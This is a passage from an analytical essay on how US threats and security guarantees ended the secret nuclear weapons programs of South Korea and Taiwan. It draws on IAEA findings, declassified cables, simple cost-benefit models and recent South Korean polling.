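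The IAEA's Board of Governors settled the matter on 26 November 2004. Its chair called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a "serious concern" but noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that there was no sign the work had continued (IAEA, 2004). The board did not find South Korea in noncompliance or refer it to the UN Security Council.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts this with the agency's treatment of Iran, which had admitted to similar failures. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, later argued that "political considerations played a dominant role" in the decision, according to Wikipedia's *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*. The board had grounds for leniency, since South Korea was cooperating by then and had no enrichment plant, but the small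 quantities involved did not excuse its false records.

### What inspectors found in Taiwan

Taiwan's 1980s plant, which violated the secret 1977 agreement, is much stronger evidence of a program moving into hiding. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Investigating Egypt and Taiwan* dates the start of construction to 1987. If that is right, the Americans stopped the work within about a year.

Taiwan may also have separated plutonium on a small scale in the 1980s, but the evidence is less clear. It signed an Additional Protocol in 1998, and inspectors took environmental samples as they had in Seoul. In October 2004, diplomats in Vienna disclosed that these samples indicated plutonium separation experiments until about the mid-1980s, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan did plutonium testing* (2004). Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council called this misleading and told the Taipei Times that Taiwan had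 done plutonium research only for nuclear power and had abandoned it in the late 1970s. A State Department official also said the experiments might date from the 1970s.

The council was less confident in private. *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004), a leaked cable from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, records a conversation in Seattle three weeks later. The council's planning director, David Yao, told American officials that INER could not satisfactorily explain samples suggesting nuclear activity in the 1980s. Some of the people who knew what had happened were dead. Alex Burkart of the State Department offered to share records from the previous thirty years and asked whether CSIST was helping, and Yao said it was.

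If INER separated plutonium in the 1980s, it was breaking the 1977 agreement while American teams were visiting. If it did so in the early or mid-1970s, the samples add little to what Washington already suspected. The IAEA had not finished its evaluation when Yao spoke, but the suspicious samples related to work done before the 1988 shutdown.

### The promises compared

The table lists each main promise and what became known afterwards. The last column measures time from the promise, not from the start of the forbidden work.

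| Promise | What continued | Who found it | Time after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, February 1973: not to buy the West German reprocessing plant | Talks with Belgian and French firms about another plant | US officials | Nine months or less |
| Taiwan, November 1973: not to acquire any reprocessing plant | New talks with European firms | US embassies | Under three years |
| Taiwan, September 1976: no reprocessing activities | Dealings with a Dutch firm | State Department | Four months |
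| Taiwan, April 1977: no enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production | Laser enrichment research, which Taiwan may have thought the agreement allowed | US inspection team | About 15 months |
| Taiwan, September 1978: no intention of developing nuclear weapons | Weapon design and a secret separation plant | CIA, with Chang's help | About nine years at most |
| Taiwan, 1988: no nuclear research in military programs | Nothing known | – | – |
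| South Korea, 1975: report nuclear material to the IAEA | Plutonium separation, enrichment and uranium metal production | IAEA | 22 years to the first trace, 28 to the first admission |
| South Korea, 1976: suspend Project 890 | Missile and explosives work | CIA | 18 months or less |
| South Korea, 1976 or 1978: limit missiles to 180 kilometres | Plans for a range of 300 to 500 kilometres | CIA | Two years or so, if the promise came first |

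There may have been little to find for part of the long delay after Taiwan's 1978 promise, so the delay doesn't prove that Taiwan had become better at hiding. The American team that came in May 1979 apparently saw no suspicious research, and Hau gave his order only in 1985. South Korea's delays are stronger evidence of successful hiding, because the plutonium experiment took place in a building under safeguards and inspectors still had no physical trace of it for 15 years.

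### Did the pressure cause the hiding?

Both governments were hiding their intentions before Washington complained. According to Han, the plan that Park approved on 8 September 1972 listed types of nuclear weapons and how many South Korea would need, but it was titled the "Atomic Nuclear Fuel Development Plan". Taiwan's military proposed its own program in 1967, and Albright and Stricker find that Taiwan used civilian cover stories throughout the program's two decades.

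American pressure may still have changed what the two countries hid. Both had tried to buy European reprocessing plants that the IAEA would have inspected, so only the purpose of the plants was secret. After those sales fell through, Taiwan began building an undeclared plant. In 1975, State Department officials had predicted that Park would make a similar move.

This sequence does not prove that the pressure caused the change. Taiwan had begun a small reprocessing facility in 1969, before the main American campaign, although Washington had just refused to sell it a plant. It might eventually have built a secret plant anyway, since a plant under safeguards would have been awkward to use for a bomb. Taiwan also lost its defence treaty with the United States in 1980, which made its military less inclined to keep its promises and gave it another reason to want the bomb.

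Hayes and Moon report that, before Project 890 ended, South Korea's ADD decided against using American technology to modify the missile's tracking radar because it feared this would expose the program. It improved the missile's onboard guidance instead. The laser research is harder to attribute to US pressure, because KAERI had begun basic work on lasers in the mid-1960s.

If American pressure caused the hiding, concealment should have increased after each protest, but if the programs were always going to be secret, hidden facilities should appear in plans from before the first protest. The most useful evidence would be orders to conceal a facility, especially if they gave a reason and had a date that historians could compare with the protests. Purchase records could show whether Taiwan started buying reprocessing equipment piecemeal before or after it lost the European plants, and building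 plans could show whether the designers always meant the 1980s plant to be secret.

The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History* explains that historians have limited access to written records and must rely on interviews with former officials. For Taiwan, much of the evidence comes from American cables, which record what the Americans discovered. Burr points out that the Americans had a lot of help in the 1970s from West German diplomats and from members of Taiwan's elite who passed on its nuclear plans. If fewer people were talking to Washington by the 1980s, the cables could make Taiwan look more secretive in that decade than it was.

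## Why did the American threats work?

American threats worked well against purchases from abroad but much less well against work a government could hide. South Korea gave up the French plant but later separated plutonium in secret. Taiwan dropped one European deal after another, then started building its own plant. Both governments' behavior makes more sense if they were weighing what they would gain by continuing against what Washington might do about it.

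### The client's choice

A government that stops a weapons program loses whatever the program was worth to it. A government that continues keeps that value but risks punishment, which can only follow if the patron finds out and then does what it threatened. Stopping is the better choice when:

chance of detection × chance that the patron carries out its threat × loss if it does > value of keeping the program

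The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. A full program is worth 10 units to the client, punishment would mean a loss of 60 units, and there is a 50% chance that the patron would carry out the punishment if the program were detected. The client's expected loss is the chance of detection times 0.5 times 60.

| Choice | Value to the client | Chance of detection | Expected loss | Net result |
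|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a plant openly | 10 | 100% | 30 | −20 |
| Build a plant in secret, poorly hidden | 10 | 50% | 15 | −5 |
| Build a plant in secret, well hidden | 10 | 20% | 6 | +4 |
| Run a few small experiments in secret | 2 | 5% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Stop everything | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the client should stop a full program if the chance of detection is above one in three and continue in secret if it is lower. The threat rules out the open purchase but makes the well-hidden plant the client's best choice. State Department officials feared a similar outcome in 1975, when they predicted that Park would carry on covertly. A harsher threat can make up for poor intelligence, but it has to be much harsher. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the punishment must exceed 100 units to make stopping the better choice.

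The risk of detection also grows over time. A program with a 15 per cent chance of discovery each year has a 28 per cent chance of being discovered within two years, 56 per cent within five and 80 per cent within ten. In the 1980s, Taiwan planned to get ready and then build a bomb within three to six months of an order. One attraction of this plan was that the final, most incriminating steps would have been brief, although Taiwan still needed a separation plant beforehand.

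Real governments, including Park's, are less calculating than the formula assumes. It also assumes that a client can avoid punishment by stopping. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warns that the United States has since punished adversaries such as Iraq, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programs, which makes sanctions less useful as a threat.

### How likely was discovery?

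Detection of South Korea's purchase of the French plant was almost certain, because the seller confirmed the deal to the Americans. Small secret projects inside the country were harder to detect. In 1982 a few scientists with a hot cell separated plutonium, and inspectors found no trace of it for 15 years. Hayes and Moon conclude that even a military dictatorship could not run a clandestine weapons program in South Korea without the United States quickly realising it. That seems right for a project with hundreds of staff and foreign suppliers, but it is too strong as a general rule.

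Small experiments could not produce enough material for a bomb, however, and by 1978 the ways to get plutonium on a larger scale looked unpromising. According to the CIA report that Hayes and Moon describe, South Korea would have had to build its own reprocessing plant, because the United States had blocked the foreign ones. It also needed American or Canadian consent to reprocess the fuel from its power reactors, and diverting even a few fuel assemblies carried a high risk of detection.

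Taiwan had even more people watching it. American teams and IAEA inspectors visited regularly, and the Institute for Science and International Security reports that the United States and China exchanged limited information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations". Even so, Taiwan began building its secret plant while one of INER's senior officials was working for the CIA.

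A government decides whether to cheat based on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, and Taiwan's leaders did not know that Chang was an informant. A secret informant helps the patron catch a violation but does not deter one. Inspectors and cameras can do both, though they also show the client which places to avoid when building a secret plant.

### Would Washington carry out its threats?

Nicholas Miller's *Article Review 50* (2016), a review of research on West Germany's nuclear ambitions, suggests several reasons why a client might start a weapons program despite the risk that its patron will punish it. The client may gamble on secrecy, or it may want a program it can trade away for money or commitments. Clients may also have doubted that the United States would act, because it had no credible reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

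South Korea's planners doubted American threats, given how Washington treated Israel. The threat to the Kori II loan was more believable because the administration did not fully control the money. The State Department papers by Habib and colleagues show that congressional committees had postponed their hearings on the loan on the condition that the president of the Export-Import Bank notify them, 25 days before signing, that the administration was satisfied with the arrangements for preventing proliferation. American diplomats could therefore truthfully tell Seoul that goodwill in the State Department would not be enough to secure the loan.

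The department used fuel supplies in a similar way. South Korea's first power reactor, Kori I, was due to receive American fuel in August 1975, and officials planned to recommend the export licence once Seoul had confirmed that Washington could veto reprocessing. They thought the prospects for the larger request were "reasonably good" because they expected South Korea to value its civil nuclear program more than the reprocessing plant. They also considered opening with a threat to oppose any more American reactors for South Korea, but decided it was unnecessary and might backfire.

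Washington did not always use the leverage it had. Bell et al. (2023) describe a growing consensus among scholars that non-proliferation was a core feature of American strategy after the Second World War, although some presidents cared about it more than others. Lanoszka thinks this can be overstated. He points out that the United States had technological leverage over Japan's reprocessing but largely refrained from using it. President Lyndon Johnson also declined to use Britain's economic weakness to make it give up its nuclear submarines, partly because he wanted Britain to keep up its military commitments abroad. South Korea was an easier target, and after India's 1974 test the United States wanted to show that it was serious about non-proliferation.

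Congress gradually made the threats harder to dismiss. In June 1976 it passed the Symington Amendment, which cut off economic and military aid to countries that dealt in enrichment technology without accepting IAEA rules and inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 also put a violator's nuclear imports from the United States at risk. CNAS argues that Washington's main difficulty before such laws was that its threats lacked credibility, because it had no record of imposing sanctions for proliferation.

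The 1978 Act came too late to explain Park's suspension of Project 890 or Taiwan's 1977 agreement, but it gave more weight to Secretary of State Vance's warning in September 1978 that Taiwan could lose its nuclear imports from the United States over laser enrichment. However, a stronger law does not improve detection. In the invented example, if the chance of punishment after detection rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the client should stop once the chance of detection reaches 21 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. The well-hidden plant has a 20 per cent chance of detection, so it is still just worth building. Taiwan started its secret plant in the 1980s, when the Act was already in force.

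### What could the clients lose?

South Korea stood to lose far more than the credits for Kori II, because its whole energy policy was at stake. Hayes and Moon, again drawing on the CIA's report, write that by 1978 South Korea had invested about five billion dollars in reactors with a capacity of nearly five gigawatts, largely with financing from the US Export-Import Bank. Washington could leave those reactors without fuel or refuse to finance the next ones.

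South Korea badly needed the electricity. Lanoszka reports that its coal and oil imports each grew twentyfold between 1960 and 1975, and that the imported share of its energy rose from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent by the early 1970s. He adds that the United States accounted for most of the country's debt and trade, and that nearly all its foreign direct investment came from the United States and Japan.

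In an August 1977 memorandum that Hayes and Moon quote, the CIA warned that a sharp break over nuclear weapons could also endanger the credits South Korea used to buy American arms and worsen trade relations. But such a break could prompt Park to restart the weapons program, so Washington had reason to threaten these losses but not to impose them.

Taiwan's potential losses are harder to express in dollars. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that defying Washington would have lost Taiwan the enriched uranium for its power reactors, critical imports for its defence and civilian industries, and the support of its closest ally. Taiwan had no power reactor running until 1977, so losing American fuel would have done little harm when Washington first complained about reprocessing. By 1988 it would have done far more. Lanoszka writes that the United States also threatened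 to stop shipments of heavy water, which the TRR needed.

The security relationship changed in the opposite direction. After the defence treaty ended, Taiwan had to rely on American arms sales and on weaker political commitments, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 and the Six Assurances of 1982. Taiwan seems more likely to have persisted because its leaders expected to keep the plant hidden than because, as Lanoszka suggests, they thought they had little left to lose. The government depended on the United States for both its weapons and its reactor fuel, so it still had a great deal to lose, and it gave way almost at once in January 1988.

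### Why not find another supplier?

Neither South Korea nor Taiwan could easily replace what the United States provided. According to Lanoszka, American reactors were the cheapest and best suited to South Korea's needs, but they ran on low-enriched uranium. The United States supplied the vast majority of this fuel on the world market outside of Soviet and Chinese production, and neither the Soviet Union nor China was a realistic supplier for Seoul or Taipei.

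Canadian power reactors ran on natural uranium, so they didn't need enriched fuel, but Canada was working with Washington. Even if South Korea had found another seller for the reprocessing plant, it would still have needed fuel and loans for its power reactors.

The loans were especially hard to replace. When South Korea was planning its first reactors in the late 1960s, private banks would not finance them, according to Multinational Monitor (1984). The reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and the US foreign aid agency lobbied the Export-Import Bank for a loan. The bank doubted the South Korean economy but agreed to lend, apparently because South Korea was an important ally. Les Jantz, who had been Westinghouse's project director there, said the loan offer "was part of our defense commitment to the country".

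The line between economic and military support was therefore never very clear. A lender with no interest in the alliance would have judged South Korea as an ordinary borrower, and the first private lenders to do so had refused. By the end of the 1970s the country was much richer and might have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price, but it kept going back to the same bank. In September 1979, nearly three years after Park suspended the weapons project, the state electricity company applied for a loan for two more reactors (Nautilus Institute, *Loan Application for Korea Nuclear Units 7&8*, 2012).

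### Sanctions, intelligence or military threats?

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) gives the fullest argument that dependence makes sanctions effective. Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programs that are already under way, but Miller thinks this record is misleading. He argues that since the late 1970s, when American threats became credible, governments that depend on the United States have mostly avoided starting weapons programs because they could foresee the sanctions. The governments that went ahead were isolated and inward-looking, so sanctions could not hurt them much. Researchers who count only the cases in which Washington imposed sanctions therefore see many failures and miss the programs that never began.

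Miller supports this with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The argument is persuasive but hard to prove, since a program that a government decided not to start usually leaves no record. Some dependent governments may have decided against nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as the spread of the NPT.

South Korea and Taiwan had already started their programs, so their cases need a further explanation. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller argues that a credible threat can stop an existing program if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions, because it then learns that sanctions are more likely than it thought. His examples include Taiwan and Pakistan, though Pakistan later built a bomb.

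Lanoszka disputes this account of Taiwan. By his summary, Miller believes that Taiwanese officials were unsure how strictly Washington would apply the new laws until the Symington Amendment took effect in August 1977, and that they stopped once they understood the penalties. Lanoszka replies that the United States found a secret enrichment program within a year and a secret reprocessing program about a decade later, and concludes that American intelligence was the key to success.

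The enrichment work is weaker evidence than Lanoszka suggests, because Taiwan may have believed the 1977 agreement allowed some of it. The later plant is a serious problem for Miller's argument. Vance had explicitly threatened Taiwan's nuclear supplies before Taiwan began building it, so its leaders almost certainly knew the penalties. They probably underestimated the risk of detection instead.

But intelligence alone could not have closed the plant, because Taiwan could have gone on building if Washington had made no threats. The formula multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of punishment, so the client has little to fear if either is close to zero. Taiwan gave way in 1988 because Washington was well informed and Taiwan stood to lose a lot.

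Lanoszka argues more broadly that economic and technological leverage works better than military threats. He doubts that a patron can relieve a client's fear of abandonment by threatening to abandon it, and he thinks the threat is hard to believe because ending an alliance would do so much damage elsewhere. A threat to cut off loans, technology or reactor fuel is easier to carry out. He expects sanctions to work best when they directly target the client's nuclear industry, and he thinks that targeting South Korea's young nuclear power program mattered more than any general threat to its economy.

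His comparison with Europe supports his argument. France was also a military ally of the United States, but it had no comparable economic or technological weakness for Washington to exploit, and it built a fully independent nuclear force. Britain was economically weaker and came to rely on American missiles for its nuclear force.

The two kinds of threat are harder to separate in South Korea, because Seoul heard them together. Lanoszka cites an undated note in which the British ambassador recorded a conversation with Sneider. According to the note, Sneider had orders to tell Park that if South Korea went ahead, the Americans would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw their nuclear weapons from the country. The economic threat was probably the more believable one, but this evidence doesn't show whether it would have been enough alone.

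### Other reasons to stop

Some explanations offered as alternatives to American pressure are reasons the pressure worked. Others suggest that the programs might have ended with less pressure. A reduced military threat is a poor explanation for the end of either program. Lanoszka notes that North Korea remained aggressive and that Park believed war could break out at any time, while Taiwan gave up its program without settling its conflict with China.

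South Korea had little to give up in 1976. In a mid-1970s study with contributions from other agencies, the CIA found that the country had only "modest facilities for nuclear research" and had just taken its first steps in nuclear power. This weakness, rather than the threats, explains why Park suspended the whole project eleven months after cancelling the French plant. By then the project had few results and no obvious source of plutonium.

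The project's weakness does not explain why Park gave up the plant, since the plant would have supplied what the project most lacked. It also cannot explain why Taiwan gave up its program, which in 1988 had advanced weapon designs and a large stock of used fuel. Lanoszka is right to warn against treating South Korea as proof of the power of American coercion. Taiwan is the harder test, and Washington needed far longer to end the program there.

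An American threat may have influenced President Park through officials in his own government. His ministers had been afraid even to mention the threat to him, but the CIA believed that some officials turned against Project 890 in late 1975. These officials also help to explain why South Korea's restraint lasted. When the project ended, Park put one of them, O Won-chol, in charge of reorganising nuclear research. O made the research institutes submit their plans for cabinet review, which left them less free to pursue projects of their own.

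Given their timing, these officials seem to have passed on American pressure more than they acted independently of it. They may not have been opponents at all. Hayes and Moon report that, according to other historians, nobody else in the government could challenge the trio of Park, O and ADD's head, Shim Mun-taik. If so, Park's own judgement mattered far more than any debate among his officials.

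**Export-led growth.** The political scientist Etel Solingen, as summarised by Lanoszka, argues that leaders who stay in power by delivering growth through trade avoid nuclear weapons because a bomb could isolate their country and frighten its neighbours. Leaders who rely on nationalism and self-sufficiency have less to fear from this. Her argument would help explain, as the others do not, why Park cared so much about loans and reactors that a more isolated ruler might have given up.

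Solingen's argument does not easily explain why Park started the program, since he had already been promoting exports for about a decade. Lanoszka also finds her evidence thin. One statement she quotes is Park's call to end wasteful activities, but Park did not say he meant nuclear weapons. And after a gunman from Japan killed Park's wife in 1974, Park encouraged large anti-Japanese protests, although Japan was one of South Korea's main investors. Still, Park may have believed he could have both growth and a nuclear option until the Americans made him choose. In that case, Solingen's theory explains why he stopped better than it explains why he started.

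**New leaders.** Chun scrapped what remained of South Korea's programs, though the United States did not repeat its 1975 campaign of threats. He needed recognition, which made American approval unusually valuable to him, and he was less attached to Park's projects. The change of leader explains the dismissals of 1980 and 1981 better than the earlier threats do. But it cannot explain why Park suspended Project 890, and KAERI's scientists still secretly separated plutonium under Chun.

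Park's death has also encouraged a rumour in South Korea that the CIA had him assassinated to end the weapons program. Hayes and Moon think the agency's 1978 report counts against this, because its analysts were not very worried about what was left of the program.

In Taiwan, Chiang made the 1977 agreement and stayed in power for another decade, so a concession did not require a new leader. The final American campaign was already under way when he died, though his death may have made it easier. Lee was a new president with a weak hold on the army, and he could hardly risk losing American support.

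## Did security guarantees matter as much as threats?

South Korea started its weapons program, and Taiwan kept its program going, partly because each government feared losing American protection. Park gave up the French plant after the US ambassador had put the alliance in question, and Lee closed Taiwan's program when he badly needed American support. Both decisions are surprising, because a threat to withdraw American protection should have made the bomb more attractive.

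The Cold War record fits badly with the usual theory of alliances, which leaves out threats and treats a security guarantee as a substitute for the bomb. Under that theory, a client that trusts its patron should not want nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, counted 27 American clients, 12 of which explored or pursued them. Miller points out in his review of the article that some of the 12 had large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons on their soil. Lanoszka adds that five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered the bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members, though Moscow gave its allies much less choice.

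### A threat with a promise attached

Gerzhoy argues that a client in a dangerous region can never be sure its patron will still protect it in ten or twenty years. It therefore wants both the guarantee and a bomb as insurance, and more reassurance will not change that. The patron has to make the client choose, by threatening to end its military protection if the weapons work continues and promising to maintain or increase it if the work stops. The threat succeeds if the client depends heavily on the patron's forces.

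An invented example shows why the promise matters as much as the threat. Suppose the client thinks its own bomb would be enough to keep it safe half the time if the patron abandoned it. If it stops, it has only the patron's protection. If it continues, its chance of being safe is:

chance of protection + (chance of abandonment × chance that its own bomb is enough)

| What the client expects | Protection if it stops | Protection if it continues | Chance of being safe if it continues | Safer choice |
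|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong guarantee and no threat | 90% | 90% | 95% | Continue |
| A threat and a believable promise | 90% | 20% | 60% | Stop |
| A threat and a doubtful promise | 50% | 20% | 60% | Continue |
| Withdrawal whatever it does | 20% | 20% | 60% | Continue |

A strong guarantee isn't enough by itself because the client loses nothing by continuing its program, and neither is a threat, because the client expects to lose its protection even if it stops. The example assumes the patron knows what the client is doing.

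The bomb's effectiveness also matters. If it would be enough to protect the client only 30 per cent of the time, the client with a doubtful promise would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe if it stopped and 44 per cent if it continued. A program that is years from producing a bomb is easier to end, because the client could lose its protection long before it had a bomb to replace it.

Gerzhoy tested his argument on West Germany between 1954 and 1969, when no American ally had a stronger guarantee. West Germany was protected by a treaty and hundreds of thousands of American troops, and a NATO plan gave its own soldiers access to American nuclear weapons. Its leaders were still interested in nuclear weapons of their own, and in 1957 and 1958 they discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy. By Gerzhoy's account, they backed away only because the United States combined coercion with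 assurances. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969.

The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles. After President Johnson abandoned the idea, West German leaders again began to consider acquiring nuclear weapons, which suggests how much the assurances mattered. Miller finds the theory unclear about which assurances matter. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation on strategy, but West Germany already had many American troops when the plan's cancellation unsettled it. If researchers can always identify the missing assurance afterwards, the theory becomes difficult to disprove.

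Lanoszka raises a more basic objection, that threatening to abandon a client adds to the fear that made it want a bomb. Even a client that complies may come away with less trust in the patron's promise to protect it.

He thinks clients judge a guarantee mainly by the American conventional troops stationed with them, more than by written pledges or even nuclear weapons. A large, sudden withdrawal is therefore especially likely to lead a client to start a nuclear program. To undo the damage, the patron must credibly restore or preserve its troop levels, which is hard if its reasons for withdrawing still apply. This is partly why he prefers loans and fuel as leverage.

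Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, examined West Germany and South Korea and concluded that threats and guarantees work only in combination, and that a patron relying on either one alone encourages its ally to hedge. The United States tried to threaten and reassure South Korea at the same time.

### Reassuring Seoul

Washington began reassuring Park before he had heard its demand to cancel the French purchase. His frightened ministers had apparently not yet told him about it when Defense Secretary Schlesinger met him on 27 August 1975. In June Schlesinger had spoken publicly about using nuclear weapons against North Korea. In private, according to Hayes and Moon, he and Park agreed that Seoul was more vulnerable to nuclear attack than Pyongyang, and that their forces could cope with a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. This reassured Park about South Korea's defences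 and also weakened the military case for a South Korean bomb.

Park was also impressed by a war plan that two American generals introduced in 1975. Under it, allied forces would respond to an invasion by attacking northwards and trying to win quickly.

A year later he saw a more dramatic demonstration. On 18 August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom, in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, in a fight over a poplar tree that blocked the view. The United States sent warships to the North Korean coast and B-52 bombers on daily practice runs that North Korean radar could detect. It then sent soldiers to cut down the tree. The American commander, General Richard Stilwell, had permission to fire on North Korean barracks if anyone interfered. Kissinger said later that month that he had never seen the North Koreans so scared.

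Hayes and Moon write that this response went beyond what Park had expected, and they consider American shows of commitment the main reason he backed down in 1976. In 1969, by contrast, Nixon had not retaliated for the loss of a reconnaissance plane. But the show of force cannot explain why Park gave up the French plant, because he had done that in January. Hayes and Moon attribute the December suspension partly to the show of force and partly to the threat to South Korea's nuclear power program.

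The December date also fits poorly with their argument, because Jimmy Carter had won the presidential election a month earlier after promising to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. If Park cared most about confidence in American protection, that was an odd time to suspend the project. The reassurance probably made stopping feel less dangerous, while the threats and the project's poor results gave him the reasons to stop.

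### Carter's withdrawal

On 26 January 1977, six days after taking office, Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea along with the 2nd Infantry Division, the last American combat division there. Park had suspended Project 890 only the month before. If he had expected more protection in return, he was now due to get less, and there was no condition he could meet to keep the troops.

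Lanoszka describes a conversation in mid-1977 in which a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the US ambassador that Washington could prevent a South Korean bomb by giving the country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador thought this made no sense, since South Korea already had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Only the plan for the ground troops had changed, but that had apparently made South Koreans doubt the rest of the guarantee.

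South Korea resumed its missile work that September. In 1978 the CIA judged that the country's future nuclear decisions would depend most on how reliable American protection seemed and how close a North Korean attack appeared, but it found no sign that South Korea had resumed designing warheads. The planned troop withdrawal encouraged hedging but did not revive the whole project. South Korea still needed American loans and reactor fuel, and most of the troops had not yet left.

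Washington then began restoring its security guarantee. In November 1978 the United States and South Korea set up the Combined Forces Command, which put their forces under an American general with a South Korean deputy. Officers from both countries planned for war in the same headquarters, which made it harder for the United States to stay out of a war in Korea. Lanoszka points out that joint planning also helps a protector restrain the ally it protects.

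In July 1979 Carter suspended the withdrawal after only a few thousand troops had left. New intelligence had shown that North Korea's army was much larger than analysts had thought, and many in Congress and his own administration opposed the plan. A possible South Korean bomb was at most a secondary reason. Park was assassinated three months later, so it is impossible to know whether the decision would have changed his nuclear plans.

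His successor, Chun, received a clearer assurance in February 1981, when President Reagan told him in Washington that the United States had no plans to withdraw its ground troops. Chun had begun his cuts the previous September, before Reagan's election, so the assurance did not prompt them, though it may have made them easier to continue.

### Taiwan without a treaty

Taiwan's case suggests that a client state can give up a nuclear weapons program without a security guarantee. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, and did not restore it or send troops back when Taiwan gave up its program in 1988. Albright and Stricker conclude that Taiwan could denuclearise without first solving its security problem.

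Taiwan still had some protection. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 made it American policy to supply defensive weapons, to keep the ability to resist force against the island, and to treat an attempt to settle its future by force as a matter of "grave concern". The law does not oblige the United States to fight. In August 1982 Washington told Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but promised Taipei, in the Six Assurances, that it had not agreed to a date for ending them.

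These sales gave Washington influence because Taiwan had few other places to buy weapons. When the Netherlands agreed to sell it two submarines in the early 1980s, Beijing downgraded diplomatic relations with the Dutch. Losing the treaty therefore made Taiwan depend more on American arms, though it had less reason to trust American promises.

The assurances could also help the weapons program. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to sell Taiwan a more advanced fighter but let American companies help develop the Indigenous Defense Fighter, the aircraft that Taiwan's weapon designers chose to carry the bomb.

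The danger from China had eased somewhat by the time the program closed. Taiwan had allowed its residents to visit relatives on the mainland since November 1987, and Beijing was on good terms with Washington. The conflict remained unsettled, but there was no crisis when Lee gave up the program.

The evidence that guarantees mattered is weaker for Taiwan than for South Korea. Taiwan worked on reprocessing while its defense treaty with the United States was in force, so a guarantee was not enough to prevent the work. It gave up its most advanced program eight years after the treaty ended, so a guarantee was not necessary to stop it. Losing the treaty may still have prolonged the program, because Taiwan's military planned to hold out alone for several months. Gerzhoy's theory fits Taiwan only if arms sales and an ambiguous US commitment count as military protection. Lanoszka's emphasis on economic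 and technological dependence fits better.

### South Korea's debate today

South Koreans now openly debate whether to build nuclear weapons, which Park pursued in secret. *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (Kelly 2025) traces the recent debate to two events in 2017. North Korea tested a missile that could reach the American mainland, so defending Seoul might put American cities at risk. Donald Trump also took office, and his comments about South Korea raised fears of American abandonment to their highest level in decades.

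Most South Koreans support having nuclear weapons, though polls differ on how many. The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026), a February survey of 1,000 people by a Seoul think tank, found a record 80 per cent in favour. Gallup Korea found 65 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against in late August, according to 김 (2026), in *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성* ("65 per cent say South Korea should have nuclear weapons"). In the Gallup poll, 78 per cent of people who support the conservative People Power Party were in favour, as were 60 per cent of those who support President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party.

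People with more influence over policy are less enthusiastic. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* describes a survey of South Korean officials, legislators, academics and business leaders in which only 34 per cent favoured nuclear weapons and the rest were opposed or uncertain.

In the February poll, confidence that Washington would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by ten percentage points to 59 per cent, but support for a South Korean bomb also rose, from 76 to 80 per cent. Distrust of the United States is therefore unlikely to be the only reason South Koreans want a bomb. Some 97 per cent supported the alliance, so many people evidently want both the alliance and a bomb, as Gerzhoy would expect.

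Support among respondents fell to 63 per cent if a bomb would bring international sanctions, and to 52 per cent if American troops would leave. The prospect of losing the troops thus put off about a third of the supporters, and the prospect of sanctions about a fifth. This suggests that threatening to withdraw troops would still influence the public, perhaps more than threatening sanctions. But it is easy to accept a hypothetical consequence in a survey, and a government would also have to consider its reactors, exports and arms supplies.

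### Doubts about American protection

Several American moves since that poll have given South Koreans new reasons for doubt. In August 2026 Trump ordered cuts to joint military exercises. ABC News' *Trump's slight of South Korea in favor of North* (2026) reported that the decision raised wider security concerns, and Fitzgerald's *There's a history to what Trump's up to regarding troops in Korea* (2026) placed it in the history of American troop policy. Lee responded by stressing that a solid alliance strengthened the country's security (Washington Examiner, *South Korea president stresses US alliance*, 2026). A Pew Research Center survey published that month found that South Koreans' opinion of the United States had fallen to its lowest level in more than two decades (The Star, *S. Koreans’ views of US, under Trump, plunge to two-decade low*, 2026).

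The command structure of 1978 is now part of the same debate. South Korea took back peacetime control of its forces in 1994, but an American general would still command them in a war, and the two governments plan to transfer that role to a South Korean general. The Korea Times' *Trump may view OPCON transfer as path to US troop withdrawal* (2026) quotes American experts who think Trump may see the transfer as a way to reduce or remove US troops. One of them, Victor Cha, said Congress could set a minimum number of troops but that Trump might find ways around it. Vincent Brooks, a former commander of US forces in South Korea, argued that the transfer should wait until the allies meet the agreed conditions.

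In *Anxious and Indispensable*, Costlow (2025) sees a conflict in American policy towards allies generally. Washington wants them to trust its protection while telling them to do more of the defending. Costlow warns that, at worst, some may respond by starting nuclear weapons programs.

Like Carter's order, the cuts to the exercises did not depend on what South Korea did about nuclear weapons. A government cannot use withdrawing its troops as a threat if its client expects them to leave anyway.

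### Technology that Washington once refused

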